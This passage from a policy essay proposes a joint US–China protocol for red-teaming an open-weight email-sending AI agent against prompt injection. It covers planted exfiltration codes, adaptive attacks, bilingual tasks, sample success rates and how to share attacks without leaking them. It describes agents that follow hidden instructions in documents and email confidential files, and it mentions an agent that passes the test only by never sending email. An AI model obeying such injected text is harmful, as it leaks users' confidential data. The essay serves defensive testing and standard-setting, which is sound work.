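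| Final tasks | Each side secretly writes 20. Each attack faces the other side's 20, with 20 trials per task in each language combination |
| Languages | Request and document each in English or Chinese, which gives four combinations |
| Judging | A program searches outgoing email for a code planted in the file. People from both sides check a sample |
| Ordinary use | The 40 shared tasks again without an attack, to see whether the agent does its job |
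| Containment | No internet connection, simulated email, and a named person who watches and can stop the run |
| Report | Model version, all settings, every attack tried, and results by attack, task, language and access |
| Withheld from the other side | Attacks on any other model, and anything about unreleased products |

The rule for the attacker's goal doesn't use the word *anquan* or either of its English translations, "safety" and "security". Kimmel points out that the two countries can use words such as "safety", "controllability" and "reliability" with different aims, such as protecting users or protecting domestic technology from foreign threats. Two laboratories can agree on whether a file has left the building without first resolving that difference. The standard would be written in both languages, and each laboratory would work from the version in its own language. A translation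 mistake might then show up as a difference between the two sets of results.

A program can do most of the judging by checking for the planted code, but it would miss an agent that paraphrased the confidential file and left out the code. Two people from each side therefore read the same 200 runs that the program scored as failed attacks. If they find no successful attacks among them, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of all runs scored as failures were actually successes. With a reported success rate of 12%, the true rate could then be up to about 1.3 percentage points higher.

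The runs without an attack would expose an agent that resists attacks only because it never sends any email.

Developers would soon train on the ten fixed attacks, so these serve only to check that the two laboratories have set up the test in the same way. The adaptive attacks and secret tasks, which change in every round, test the model itself. Each laboratory would send a digital fingerprint of its task file before seeing the other side's attack, so that it can later show it hasn't altered the tasks. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents, which reveals nothing useful about them but changes if anyone edits the file.

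### Which model to test and what could leak

The model has to be open-weight, because neither government will give the other's testers special access to a closed one. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic included no Chinese institutions in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos, and that its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Asia Society describes a wider dispute in which Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system's safety without access to it, and US officials readily interpret this as a demand for American technology. Using an open-weight model avoids this dispute.

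Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, with access only for approved users. Later rounds might then have no recent Chinese model to test. An older model would be enough for a first round, and one from a third country would spare both sides the embarrassment of seeing their own model hijacked.

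Testing an older model also reduces the danger from leaked attacks. The fixed attacks are already public, but the adaptive ones would be new, and a criminal who obtained them could try them on other agents. In Gray Swan's 2026 competition, attacks that had worked on a weak open-weight model failed completely against the most robust closed one, so attacks on an old model would probably threaten mainly other old models. Some companies still run old models, so the laboratories should exchange the adaptive attacks privately, warn the model's developer and publish only a general description with the success rates. Outsiders could then repeat the fixed part of the test but not the adaptive part.

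People who favour sharing safety methods with rivals sometimes point out that American scientists told the Soviet Union about technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison supports sharing defences more than sharing attacks, even if a rival needs the attacks to test its defences. The risk of sharing attacks seems acceptable for prompt injection, because criminals and intelligence services in both countries can already find plenty of them online. It would not be acceptable for biology, where Singer's limits should apply in full.

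### The first round

The laboratories would begin with the fixed attacks. Each would run ten attacks on 40 tasks in four language combinations, with five trials each, for a total of 8,000 runs. If the American laboratory reported that 12% succeeded and the Chinese one reported 15%, something in their set-ups must differ, because with the same attacks, tasks and model, chance would rarely produce a gap of much more than one percentage point. They could then compare their results by language to help find the difference.

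| Request | Document | American laboratory | Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 12% | 12% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 13% | 12% |
| Chinese | English | 11% | 12% |
| English | Chinese | 12% | 24% |

Nearly all of the gap comes from English requests about Chinese documents. The engineers compare their logs and find that the American laboratory had added a program that translated Chinese documents into English whenever the request was in English, which garbled some of the hidden instructions. The engineers add a sentence to the standard requiring that the agent receive each document unaltered, and the American laboratory repeats that quarter of the test.

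Nobody was dishonest in this example, and neither laboratory's overall figure looked odd by itself. If the laboratories had tested different closed models, officials would probably have attributed the three-point difference to the models.

After the correction, each side writes its secret tasks and the attack teams start work. Suppose the American team's best black-box attack succeeds in 35% of its 1,600 final runs, and the Chinese team's in 60%. The laboratories swap attacks and rerun them on the same tasks. The American laboratory gets 58% with the Chinese attack, which is close enough to confirm the result. The joint report should give about 60% as the model's black-box result, not the average of the two attacks' success rates.

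Part of the gap between the teams may come from the tasks, which the laboratories can check by running both teams' attacks on all 40. The rest would reflect skill or luck. If one team did much better in every round, the minimum of four people and ten days would probably be too small for a reliable test, and the engineers could raise it or ask the stronger team to explain its approach.

The first round might take six months, most of it spent on translation, software and permission from the two governments. Computing would be a minor cost.

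### Results that a rival can't check

Once the method works on a public model, each country could use it on its own closed models. *MAD problem*, a press article, suggests that the two sides could agree on how to test models without sharing their findings. Each government would then know how the other measures dangerous behaviour.

If they did share findings, McGuire's objection would apply. The standard could not stop a Chinese or American laboratory from measuring a success rate of 40% on an unreleased model and reporting 2%. Later tests of the released product might not show whether the report was false, because the developer could have changed the model or its filters. Tech Policy Press notes that China has not approved any American models for use there, so Chinese testers may struggle to get even ordinary access.

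Neither government should make a promise that depends on the other's private results. A pledge to delay a model if the rival's model scores below 5%, for example, would give the rival a reason to report a false score.

Private reports could still be of some use. Sheehan distinguishes trust in the other side's intentions, which he considers unrealistic, from confidence in its understanding of the risks. He argues that a serious conversation often shows whether the other side has worked on a problem. An engineer who has run thousands of trials can explain why the temperature setting matters or say which attacks worked only in Chinese, while an official who is bluffing usually can't. The other side can judge competence this way, but it still can't be sure that the reported results are true.

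Sheehan adds that leaders with no information will assume the other side is ignoring safety in a reckless race. A rival's report, even if unverified, might therefore ease that suspicion a little. But a false report could do harm if it led officials to relax, so they should treat any unverified report as a claim and keep running their own tests on whatever systems they can obtain.

### From the joint draft to a standards body

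After two rounds, the laboratories could send the revised text to SC 42. Either country's national member could propose it, but a joint proposal, or one from a third country such as Singapore, would raise less suspicion. Other members would find mistakes that two laboratories with the same habits had missed. They might also object to a text that the two largest AI powers had already settled, so the laboratories should send it as a draft with the test results attached, and the two countries should expect changes.

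The engineers' experience may not fit in Part 8 of the 42119 series, because Part 8 covers only text systems and this agent also sends email. The engineers could instead offer it to the group writing Part 7, on red teaming, or propose a separate technical specification.

SC 42 works too slowly to keep a list of attacks current, so the standard should contain only the rules on access, effort, trials, judging and reporting. The laboratories would keep the attacks and tasks in a separate collection that they could update every few months. Both laboratories could go on using their shared draft before the final vote, and if SC 42 weakened it to get a consensus, they could keep using the stricter version between themselves.
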